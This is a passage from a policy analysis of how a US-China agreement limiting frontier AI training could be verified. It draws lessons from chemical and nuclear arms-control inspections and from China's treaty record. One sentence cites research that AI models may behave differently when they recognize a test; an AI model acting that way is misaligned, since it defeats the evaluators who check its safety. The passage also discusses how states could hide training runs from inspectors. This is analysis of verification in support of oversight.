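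### Where chemicals and AI fall

Why do some technologies leak more than others? Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, answer with two properties of dual-use technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. An observer can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by sight, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

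Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which depends on how many tasks it can do and how cheaply people can adopt it. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or submarines, but inspecting a technology used throughout the armed forces reveals something about every part of them. In the earlier model, poor distinguishability raises τ_min and high integration lowers τ_max.

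Vaynman and Volpe apply these measures to 24 military technologies. They use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination, in which a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated. It contains cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and satellites since about 1970. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a proper verification system.

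Civilian chemical production is hard to tell apart from military production, since a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make weapons. The civilian economy also uses chemicals everywhere. Those two facts would put chemicals in the dead zone, yet inspectors have visited thousands of factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe place chemicals in a more promising group, alongside nuclear technology, because chemical weapons had only a narrow role in the armed forces. They assume that governments mind losing military secrets more than commercial ones.

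That assumption is reasonable, and they note that chemical companies did press for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. But when the military and civilian measures conflict, someone has to decide which counts for more, and here the outcome was already known. The treaty shows that a country will sometimes accept inspectors in one of its largest industries if the secrets there are mainly commercial, but it doesn't refute the theory.

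Military AI is likely to be very hard to tell from civilian AI and to spread throughout the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect both, and they conclude that attempts to control military AI will face insurmountable difficulties. The previous sections give some support to this view, because they show that the Chinese military buys from private AI companies and wants to use AI in nearly all its operations.

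But their conclusion is probably too strong for the agreements that matter most here. AI is not one of their 24 cases, and their method excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, which is most of what military AI does. Their conclusion is also about limits on military uses. Under an agreement that capped all large training runs, inspectors would need to determine how large a run was, but not whether it was military or civilian.

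Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s: the great powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, so that nobody had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. The ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A cap on frontier training would do less economic damage, because people could still use smaller models. It would not solve the problem of integration, though, because inspectors would still have to enter buildings where the same chips might serve a bank and an army on the same day.

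### How chemical inspectors avoid seeing too much

Inspections under the chemical treaty reveal few secrets, partly because the treaty limits where inspectors go. Routine visits are to declared sites, so a government knows years ahead which factories may be inspected and can keep unrelated military work elsewhere. China's laboratory at a military research institute is an exception to this separation, but the treaty tightly limits what such laboratories may make.

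Inspectors also ask narrow questions. They want to know whether production matches the declaration and whether the plant is making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They don't need to know the product's price, the names of most customers or the reaction temperature that gives the best yield, and that temperature may be the company's most valuable secret.

When inspectors need to enter a sensitive area, the host can use what the treaty calls managed access. In a challenge inspection, for example, the host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of opening them all to inspection. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. A company that doesn't want to show a control panel might let inspectors test the pipe that leads from it.

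Sampling could reveal more than any tour, because a full chemical analysis might expose a secret recipe. Inspectors rarely take samples, and when they do, their software can run in a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only the matches. Inspectors then learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent or one of its ingredients, but not what else is in it.

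The OPCW sorts the sensitive information its inspectors collect into three classification levels and restricts who may see it. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and a commission can hear disputes between members and the organization about leaks. These rules would not stop a determined spy, but a spy would learn little of value at most of these factories.

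Even so, the United States added its own protections in the law that implements the treaty. The president can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. Tucker and other supporters of the treaty worried that such exceptions would encourage other governments to make their own.

All these protections have been tested mainly in routine inspections. The trade-off would be severe in a challenge inspection, because a rival could name a military base or a weapons laboratory and have inspectors sent there within hours. No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so China had never had to decide whether to open an undeclared military site to inspectors at a rival's request.

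Evidence is also easier to destroy at a data centre than at a chemical plant. The host of a challenge inspection may keep the team outside the disputed area for up to 108 hours after it reaches the country. A factory that had been making nerve agent would struggle to remove every trace from its pipes, drains and soil in that time, whereas a data centre could delete its files in minutes.

### Counting the chips

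Suppose China and the United States had agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors arrived at a Chinese data centre containing 10,000 declared chips.

Inspectors at a data centre would begin by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could immediately start sending inspectors to do this and to install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. Some of the work might not require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and rates them as relatively established but also relatively invasive.

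Inspectors who count chips learn only what a data centre could do. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 sustains in training, 10,000 of them would reach the cap in about 29 days. The racks would look the same whether the company was using those chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

The count would reveal less than the later steps, but more than a visit to a pesticide factory. Inspectors would see how the building was powered and cooled, which would be useful to anyone planning to sabotage it. In China they would also see what kinds of chips were in the racks. If these included American chips banned from export, the United States would learn how well its controls were working and perhaps where to tighten them. If the chips were Chinese, it would learn how quickly China was replacing imports. China might reasonably worry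 that an agreement to limit training would help the United States restrict China's supply of chips.

Counting the chips at one site also doesn't show how many are at other sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors might have to cover fairly small sites. They recommend tracking chips from the factories that make them, because few companies make advanced chips and secret data centres may be hard to find.

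### Reading the records

Inspectors would use the data centre's records to find out how the chips had been used. In the earlier example, a company with 10,000 chips could not account for 6.6 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours. At the same rate of work, the missing hours would be enough for 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the cap and nearly three times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. A company could therefore hide most of a very large training run in a 30% gap in its records.

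The records prove compliance only if they are true. One way to check them is for the developer to save copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors then pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next, and see whether they get the same result. If 5% of the recorded intervals were false and a re-run always exposed a false one, re-running 60 intervals chosen at random would catch the cheating about 95% of the time.

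To re-run a developer's work, inspectors need the code, the data and the unfinished model, which are the developer's main secrets. The code shows the algorithms that let one company get more out of its chips than another. The data may include state secrets or people's private messages. Even a bare list of computing jobs could show that an intelligence agency had rented 2,000 chips for three weeks. At a chemical plant, by contrast, inspectors can do a mass balance with little more than the quantities of the listed chemicals.

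Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, though they say this would be difficult. Each government would have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the chips, the software or the building.

They are more hopeful about an approach that needs no code. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but could not join a large training run, which requires sending far more data between groups. A group that writes 100,000 tokens a second sends out less than a megabyte a second. To train a model of 100 billion parameters, the groups might have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step. Over a link of one megabyte a second, each step would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

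An inspector could check such links by looking at cables and switches, and would learn little about the models. But developers are getting better at training with less communication, so the limit would need regular revision. The limit would also make the data centre less useful for permitted work, such as training models of moderate size.

### Testing the model

Some agreements would require inspectors to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. This testing would bring inspectors closest to the model itself, which is what would be worth stealing.

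The most valuable item is the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying for its training. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so a copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector at a chemical plant could not take away the plant itself. Testing DeepSeek-V3 would reveal no secrets, because its weights are already public, like those of many other Chinese models. The risk is to models whose weights the developer keeps private, which tend to be the most capable.

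Inspectors could test a model without its weights by typing in questions and reading the answers, as a customer does. But they would have to know that they were testing the same model that the company was using elsewhere, and not a weaker version prepared for the visit. The answers may also be dangerous, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software might reveal an unknown one in the host's own banks or weapons. And a detailed test on biological weapons would show the host what the inspecting government knows about making them.

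Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside a protected area of a chip. This area would accept only code both sides have approved and would hide the weights from the inspectors. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. The host would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for China might mean trusting an American company.

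Even a perfectly secure test may not show whether an AI model is safe. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test. The last problem doesn't arise with a chemical such as mustard agent. For these reasons Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants continuous checks by independent parties rather than a single certificate, and thinks arms control inspections offer only limited guidance.

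### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Many researchers are trying to do for AI what blinded software does for chemical samples, so that an inspector learns only whether a company has kept the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan. It covers developers that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and it combines six "layers" of verification. Each layer is meant to work largely on its own, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

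| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips are doing, and secure computers re-run samples | unsolved technical problems, and the need for a trusted cluster |
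| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations in private | depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | each government spies on the other | hard for a third party to confirm |

If a data centre's operator reports that its chips were idle in March but the power meter shows them running at full load, the operator has to explain the difference. The meter reveals nothing about the model. It also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one of the same intensity, so the plan pairs it with re-running samples.

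Baker and colleagues think that states could use whistleblowers, interviews and spies with relatively little preparation. But employees in China would take a grave risk by reporting a secret state project to foreigners, and Beijing is unlikely to see more American spying as a benefit of the treaty. An agreement with China would therefore have to rely mostly on the three hardware layers, which Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around until researchers have made substantial progress.

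Cryptography offers another way to check that an answer came from the model a company says it used. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company first commits to its weights cryptographically, so that it can't change them later but doesn't have to reveal them. When the model gives an answer, the company also commits to the intermediate calculations. The inspector then picks a random path through the model, from the answer back to the question, and the company reveals only the numbers along that path. If those numbers don't fit together, the company has used a different model or changed the result.

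The inspector sees a tiny part of the weights, but the method treats the model's architecture (how its parts connect) as public. Leading companies often keep the architecture secret. The method also assumes that the envelope contained the right weights.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to help inspectors check whether a company has declared all of its work. The device would take a fingerprint of the data that goes in and out of a cluster, for comparison with the declared work. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether that work was allowed, so inspectors would need another test for that.

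Estimates of when these verification methods could work vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that rules on data centres could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort, using special hardware in each data centre and a shared data centre for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of monitoring device could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still says that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

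These views are closer than they seem. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with greater access, so an agreement could probably be verified soon if governments wanted it enough. But greater access would also expose more secrets. Today's methods mostly reveal secrets, because most of the methods that would protect them are still in development. Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would therefore have to accept a worse trade-off between verification and secrecy than governments that could wait until 2030.

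A complete halt might be an exception. In the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available. Inspectors would learn few secrets from an idle data centre, but keeping it idle would have a very high economic cost.

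### American secrets

The trade-off would apply to American data centres too, and the United States might be the first to refuse inspections. Its models are more capable, so it has more to lose from a visit, and many American officials already believe that China is taking American technology. In April 2026, a House committee held a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" (Chan, 2026).

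The accusations became more specific in September, when The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

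Someone can distil a model using only its answers, without stealing its weights or entering a building. An inspector who tests a model collects such answers. If American officials think ordinary customers can copy a valuable part of a model by asking it questions, they will also worry that Chinese inspectors could do the same with models that are not yet on sale.

The size of this leak would depend on the test. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples to pass on the abilities of its R1 model to smaller ones, a process called distillation. An inspection with 10,000 questions would yield little more than 1% of that number. An agreement could also limit the number of questions or have a neutral body keep the answers. Distillation is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short test, though it would be a stronger reason to refuse continuous access.

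A visit to the data centre itself would worry American officials more. Knowing how a company guards its weights would help anyone who later tried to steal them, and a network tap that one side had tampered with could give that side access to the network. Chinese officials would have the same fear about American inspectors and equipment. The United States restricted chemical inspections at home even though it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. It would presumably insist on much stronger exceptions for its best AI models, and China could also use any exceptions it won.

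## Reputation and reciprocity, tested against China's other arms treaties

The chemical treaty's terms favored China enough to explain why it joined. China gave up little, protected some of its trade, and gained a legal commitment from Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned on Chinese soil. But China may also have joined to improve its reputation, or because its officials had come to believe in arms control. A government that valued inspected agreements for their own sake would be more likely to accept AI inspections even at some loss to itself.

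China's other arms treaties help to separate these explanations, because some of them asked much more of China than the chemical treaty did.

### Learning or adaptation

*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019) describes how, in the mid-1990s, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tried to determine whether Chinese officials had "learned" arms control or only adapted to it. Officials who had learned would see mutual limits as a way to make China safer. Officials who had adapted would still want to maximize China's relative power, but would sign more treaties because signing helped China's image and economy. Both groups would join a treaty that required no sacrifice, so only their response to a treaty that restricted a weapon China wanted would show the difference.

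Johnston studied the nuclear test ban while governments were still negotiating it, and expected to find adaptation. On the evidence up to autumn 1995, he predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not commit in 1996 to a ban that hampered its nuclear forces. China signed the test ban treaty in September 1996.

Johnston's prediction of what China would do was wrong, but his account of its motives may still be right. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, explain the signature mainly by China's concern for its image and by foreign pressure. In the early 1990s China was trying to end the diplomatic isolation that followed the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Between 1992 and 1996 it signed three major treaties that it had criticized for years, on nuclear proliferation,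 chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Gill and Medeiros found that China's leaders justified the test ban by national interest and showed little sign of a new belief in cooperative security.

China's reputation was at stake in the chemical case. In the summer of 1993, a few months after China signed the treaty, the United States suspected that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. According to NTI, the United States kept the ship out of the Persian Gulf until a Chinese and Saudi team had searched it. The team found no such chemicals. The ship's owner demanded $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation, but the US government refused to pay.

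China's foreign ministry responded by citing its signature on the treaty as evidence of good faith. The affair also gave Beijing a reason to want an international body that could clear its name under agreed rules, though no known document shows that officials drew this lesson. They later used inspections this way in a 2005 white paper, which cited 95 OPCW inspections as evidence that China had strictly kept its obligations.

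The evidence that Chinese officials believed in the treaty is weaker. They had called for a complete ban on chemical weapons since the early 1980s, and in April 1987 China's delegate in Geneva asked for effective verification that would also protect companies' secrets. But there was no treaty to join yet, so these statements did not commit China to anything. When the final draft appeared in 1992, China complained that it covered too many factories.

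China's later conduct doesn't settle the question either. In *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, Frieman judges its record from 1985 to 2001 acceptable by international standards, though it did not always meet American expectations. But officials who had merely adapted would also comply with a treaty that required them to give up little. Johnston (2021) continues a broader version of the argument in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, disputing the common view in Washington that decades of engagement basically failed to change China's attitude to international norms.

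### The last week of April 1997

The dates of China's ratification have suggested another motive, which is that China was watching the United States. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the treaty on 30 December 1996, but the government did not deposit its ratification with the United Nations until 25 April 1997. The US Senate had voted for the treaty late the previous evening, by 74 to 26, and President Clinton completed the American ratification on the 25th, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. (NTI dates the Chinese legislature's approval to 25 April as well, but it cites a list of treaty members, and such lists record when governments deposited their papers.)

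China may have held back its ratification papers until it knew how the Senate had voted. It might not have wanted to open its factories to an organization that the United States had refused to join. The timing would have allowed this, because it was already the morning of 25 April in Beijing when the senators voted, and China's diplomats in New York had the whole working day of 25 April ahead of them.

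But there seems to be no published evidence that China waited for Washington, and the treaty's deadline explains the date equally well. A country had to ratify before 29 April to become an original member, and China ratified on Friday the 25th, with one working day left.

China had also decided to join well before the Senate voted. In January 1997 a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Chemical Arms Pact*, predicted that China would ratify soon. The treaty was then stuck in a Senate committee whose chairman seemed determined to block it. So the Senate vote affected, at most, when China submitted its ratification papers.

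China benefited from meeting the deadline because it became a member in time for the treaty's first conference, in May 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, that conference was due to choose the Executive Council and the inspectorate. Countries that ratified after 29 April had to wait 30 days to become members. If China had ratified on 30 April, it would have joined on 30 May, a week after the conference ended.

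*Farewell to arms* (1997), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, says China had hesitated over the treaty because it feared that other countries could use inspections to interfere in its domestic affairs, and that a founder's seat on the council would help it guard against this. The report wrongly says that only founders could sit on the council. Members elect the council for two-year terms, and the treaty favours countries with large chemical industries, so China could have expected a seat soon after joining, whenever it joined. The wish for a founder's seat therefore better explains why China ratified in April than why it ratified at all.

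### The treaty that China's military opposed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the strongest evidence against the view that China joins treaties only when it gives up little by joining. It bans all nuclear explosions, and China had more use for them than the other nuclear powers did. Gallagher counts 46 Chinese tests by 1996, compared with 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, and 210 by France. Britain had conducted only 45 but also received American test data.

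Because China had run so few tests, its engineers had less data for predicting how a modified warhead would behave. They wanted smaller warheads for a new generation of mobile missiles, which are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than missiles in silos. They also wanted safety features to prevent accidental explosions. China was considering missiles with several warheads each, which the other four recognized nuclear powers already had.

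Gill and Medeiros describe an internal fight over the treaty. The PLA and the nuclear weapons laboratories said China was not technically ready to stop testing. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. The leadership sided with the ministry.

Foreign pressure helped the ministry's case. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about the test site near their borders. Japan suspended its grants to China in 1995 and began negotiating its next loan package, worth about $5.3 billion, only after China had announced a halt to testing and signed the treaty.

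China thus seems to have accepted a military loss for the sake of its reputation and better relations with other countries. But the loss may have been smaller than the PLA claimed. China carried out six nuclear tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate, and made its main concessions only after announcing that one more test would end the series. In 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, the Chinese government replied that its scientists had mastered small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If either the committee or the government was right, Chinese engineers needed further tests less than outsiders had assumed.

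Gallagher still thinks China cut short a planned series of nuclear tests and lost more by stopping than the other nuclear powers did. Her explanation is closer to reciprocity than to learning or image. Chinese leaders have long held that a country needs only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. By the mid-1990s they believed Washington and Moscow were moving towards the same view, because the two had scrapped their intermediate-range missiles, agreed to deep cuts in long-range ones and brought many short-range weapons home. These changes had also helped persuade China to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

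China has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it. It has promised to ratify as soon as the United States does, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China has thus openly tied its ratification of the test ban to America's, whereas any link between the two countries' ratifications of the chemical treaty is a guess.

China announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1996 and says it has kept to it, even though India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. American officials have suspected since 2020 that China secretly carried out very small tests, which China denies. According to Gallagher, Chinese officials concluded from these years that the United States was an unreliable partner, because Congress could block a treaty and a new president could abandon one. They would have the same reason to doubt an American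 promise on AI.

### How China bargained over inspectors

The test-ban talks also show what kind of inspections China preferred when it had more influence over the rules. China joined the chemical negotiations late but took part in the test-ban talks from the start. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, says China dropped an early objection to on-site inspections, while Gallagher says it never questioned the need for them and wanted only tighter rules for starting one.

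The last big dispute was about how a suspicious country could get an inspection. The United States wanted a "red light" rule, under which an inspection would go ahead unless enough members voted to stop it. China wanted a "green light" rule, under which an inspection would need enough votes in favour. The two governments settled on a green light requiring 30 votes on a council of 51.

Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. If the council were evenly split, a chemical inspection would go ahead, but one under the nuclear test ban treaty would not. China accepted the stricter chemical rule in 1993 and bargained for the milder nuclear one three years later. This order makes sense if China cared more about protecting its nuclear sites than its chemical plants, but not if it was steadily becoming more comfortable with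 inspections.

China also worried that the few countries with good reconnaissance satellites, including the United States, would use their pictures to demand inspections for political reasons or for spying. It asked for satellites in the treaty's shared monitoring system, so that every member would have the same pictures. The United States had its own and thought this too expensive. China eventually gave way and agreed that members could use national intelligence to request an inspection.

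China has never faced a similar test over biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China joined the treaty in 1984 and has filed yearly declarations since 1988, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Governments negotiated over adding inspectors from 1995 to 2001. China generally favoured limited visits and strict conditions for investigating a suspected violation, much as it had in the test-ban talks. The United States rejected the draft agreement in July 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. China has since called for new talks and blamed Washington for preventing them, with little risk of having to accept inspections while Washington keeps refusing.

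China was quicker to accept new rules on nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. After the agency discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, it drew up an "additional protocol" that gives its inspectors more information and wider access. China signed one in 1998 and brought it into force in 2002, before any of the other four recognized nuclear powers. But each of the five negotiates its own version. China's mostly requires it to report nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and doesn't restrict its own weapons programme. China could therefore support the system while giving up almost nothing militarily.

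China has been less dependable about openness that no treaty requires. In 1998 and 1999 it did not report its arms trade to a voluntary UN register, in protest at an American entry that listed sales to Taiwan. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military exchanges with the United States and nearly all talks on nonproliferation, but there is no sign that it stopped chemical inspections. Gallagher argues that China may accept a verification measure in a binding treaty that it would reject as a stand-alone gesture. An informal arrangement for AI inspections might seem like an easier first step, but it could be the first thing China suspends in a political crisis.

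### The nuclear limits China refused

China has never joined the agreements that limit American and Russian nuclear weapons. In 1982 it offered to join talks on reductions if the two superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons. By 1988, Gill and Medeiros report, it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead. China still hasn't joined, although the American and Russian stockpiles have since fallen by more than 80% from their Cold War peak.

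This counts against the idea that China simply reciprocates what the strongest powers do. China replies that its nuclear arsenal is still far smaller than theirs. The Pentagon's December 2025 report estimated that China had just over 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand.

New START, the last of the American-Russian treaties, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. That was more than twice China's whole stockpile, so the cap would not have forced China to give up anything for years. The treaty also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, some of them at missile bases. China's smaller force depends more on keeping its missiles' locations secret, so inspections would have been a greater burden than the cap. The same could be true of an AI agreement that set a cap well above China's largest training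 runs but sent inspectors into its data centres.

New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up among the main obstacles to extending it.

Reputation helps explain why China signed the test ban but refused these limits. Almost the whole world wanted China to stop testing, including the developing countries whose support it valued. The demand that it join the American-Russian limits comes mainly from the United States and its allies. China also stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which more than 120 countries signed that December, but so did the United States and Russia. Concern for its image seems to influence China most when it would be the only major power outside a treaty.

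The table compares these cases. The ratings are rough judgments, and "exposure" means how much inspectors or declarations would reveal about China's military.

| Agreement | Military cost | Exposure | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | low, if China had no programme | very low, no inspectors | low | joined in 1984 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | very low, China kept its weapons | low | high | joined in 1992 |
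| Chemical Weapons Convention | low | low in routine inspections, high in a challenge inspection | moderate | ratified in 1997, hosts inspections |
| Nuclear test ban | moderate to high | moderate, once in force | very high | signed in 1996, not ratified |
| Additional safeguards protocol | very low | low | moderate | in force since 2002 |
| Biological inspections | uncertain | possibly high | low since the US rejection | never agreed |
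| American-Russian nuclear limits | low at first, rising as China builds | high | mainly from the United States | refused |

China joined all four agreements that required little military sacrifice and little routine exposure. It refused the nuclear limits, which would have exposed the most. Only the test ban clearly goes against this pattern, and outside pressure was strongest in that case. Because there are so few cases, and sacrifice and exposure often rise together, the table can't show which matters more.

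### How much a cheap acceptance can show

The earlier calculation about China's chemical weapons showed that accepting an undemanding treaty is weak evidence of willingness, because a reluctant government would accept it too. The same method can compare several treaties. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be generally cooperative or to join only undemanding treaties. The probabilities below are invented.

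| What China does | Chance if generally cooperative | Chance if it joins only cheap treaties | A 50% belief that it is cooperative becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| joins a cheap treaty | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| joins a costly treaty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| joins a treaty whose cost is disputed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| refuses a costly limit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| refuses a limit that most countries in its position would refuse | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |

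In the top row, the observer's new belief is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 53%. About twelve independent decisions of this kind would shift the observer's belief as much as one burdensome treaty would.

The chemical treaty belongs in the top row if the sacrifice was as small as it appears. A sympathetic observer might add that the test ban required a large sacrifice and that most countries with a small arsenal would refuse the nuclear limits. On this reading, the three decisions together raise the estimated probability that China is generally cooperative from 50% to 75%. A sceptic might say that the size of the test ban sacrifice is disputed and that China refused a limit a cooperative country would have accepted, in which case the probability falls to 31%.

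Leaving out the chemical treaty changes these results only to 73% and 29%. The two observers disagree almost entirely about nuclear weapons, and China's long record of chemical inspections does very little to settle the matter. (The calculation also treats the decisions as independent. Similar leaders made the first two within a few years of each other, so together they probably deserve less weight.)

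Gallagher argues that China's attitude to any measure depends on whether its leaders think the measure suits China's interests at the time. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* likewise advises governments to approach China on specific issues, because a general demand for its involvement "rings hollow". If they are right, a forecast of whether China would accept AI inspections should rely less on how cooperative China is in general and more on the terms it would be offered.

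### Agencies, laws and habits

The best reply to this scepticism is that the chemical treaty may have changed China. Over more than 25 years of compliance, China has created agencies, passed laws and trained people. These could make the next inspection agreement easier to accept, whatever China's original motive was.

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, describes how China adopted controls on weapons technology in stages. China first accepted the principles, then joined treaties and limited its exports, and later complied more fully. It then wrote its commitments into regulations and began to support international efforts. Medeiros credits much of this change to American pressure and incentives, but he also finds that a growing community of Chinese specialists was central at every stage.

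Many of these specialists got their start abroad. Stanford University began hosting researchers from China's foreign ministry and military institutes in the early 1980s, and some of the scholars who trained in such programmes later taught the subject at Chinese universities. By about 2000 their students were entering government. In 1997 the foreign ministry set up an arms control department, with a division for chemical and biological weapons, even though the government was cutting staff elsewhere. China also put a vice-premier in charge of carrying out the chemical treaty.

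These institutions can affect decisions. In the test ban debate, the foreign ministry knew enough to answer the military on a technical subject, and it won. Gill and Medeiros expected the new department to give foreign policy still more weight in later decisions. China would enter an AI agreement with officials who already know how to escort foreign inspectors, protect company secrets and dispute a draft report. Some of them work in the industry ministry, which handles chemical inspections and also has responsibilities for China's electronics and AI companies.

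But experience reduces some drawbacks of inspections much more than others. Suppose the drawbacks of AI inspections for China total 100 units, of which 10 are administrative work, 30 are the risk to commercial secrets and 60 are military losses (again, invented numbers). If practice with chemical inspectors halved the administrative work and cut the risk to secrets by a fifth, the total would fall to 89. China would then accept an agreement with benefits worth 95, which it would otherwise have refused, but would still refuse one with benefits worth 60.

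China's record on nuclear arms control is discouraging. It has had arms control specialists for four decades, but they have not brought it into the American-Russian limits on nuclear weapons. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Two decades earlier, Medeiros had similarly found that many Chinese officials regarded some of their nonproliferation promises as political commitments that depended on relations with Washington.

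Trained officials can also become better at keeping inspectors out. The PLA has its own arms control experts, whose job includes protecting Chinese weapons programmes from foreign limits. Chinese diplomats have used their knowledge of the chemical treaty to argue for lighter factory inspections. Habit would probably do more to make AI inspections run smoothly after China had agreed to them than to make China agree.

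## What China has said and done about checking AI agreements

China's record with other weapons is only weak evidence of how it would treat AI inspections. Its statements and conduct on AI should count for more, but there are few to draw on so far. China has made no binding commitment to let outsiders check its AI. In 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the wording the two governments published on AI doesn't provide for verification or inspection. Chinese scholars discuss verification more freely than officials do. Chips that report their own location are one possible way to check an AI agreement, but when the Chinese government suspected in 2025 that American chips could do this, it treated the capability as a security threat.

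### What the two governments agreed in 2026

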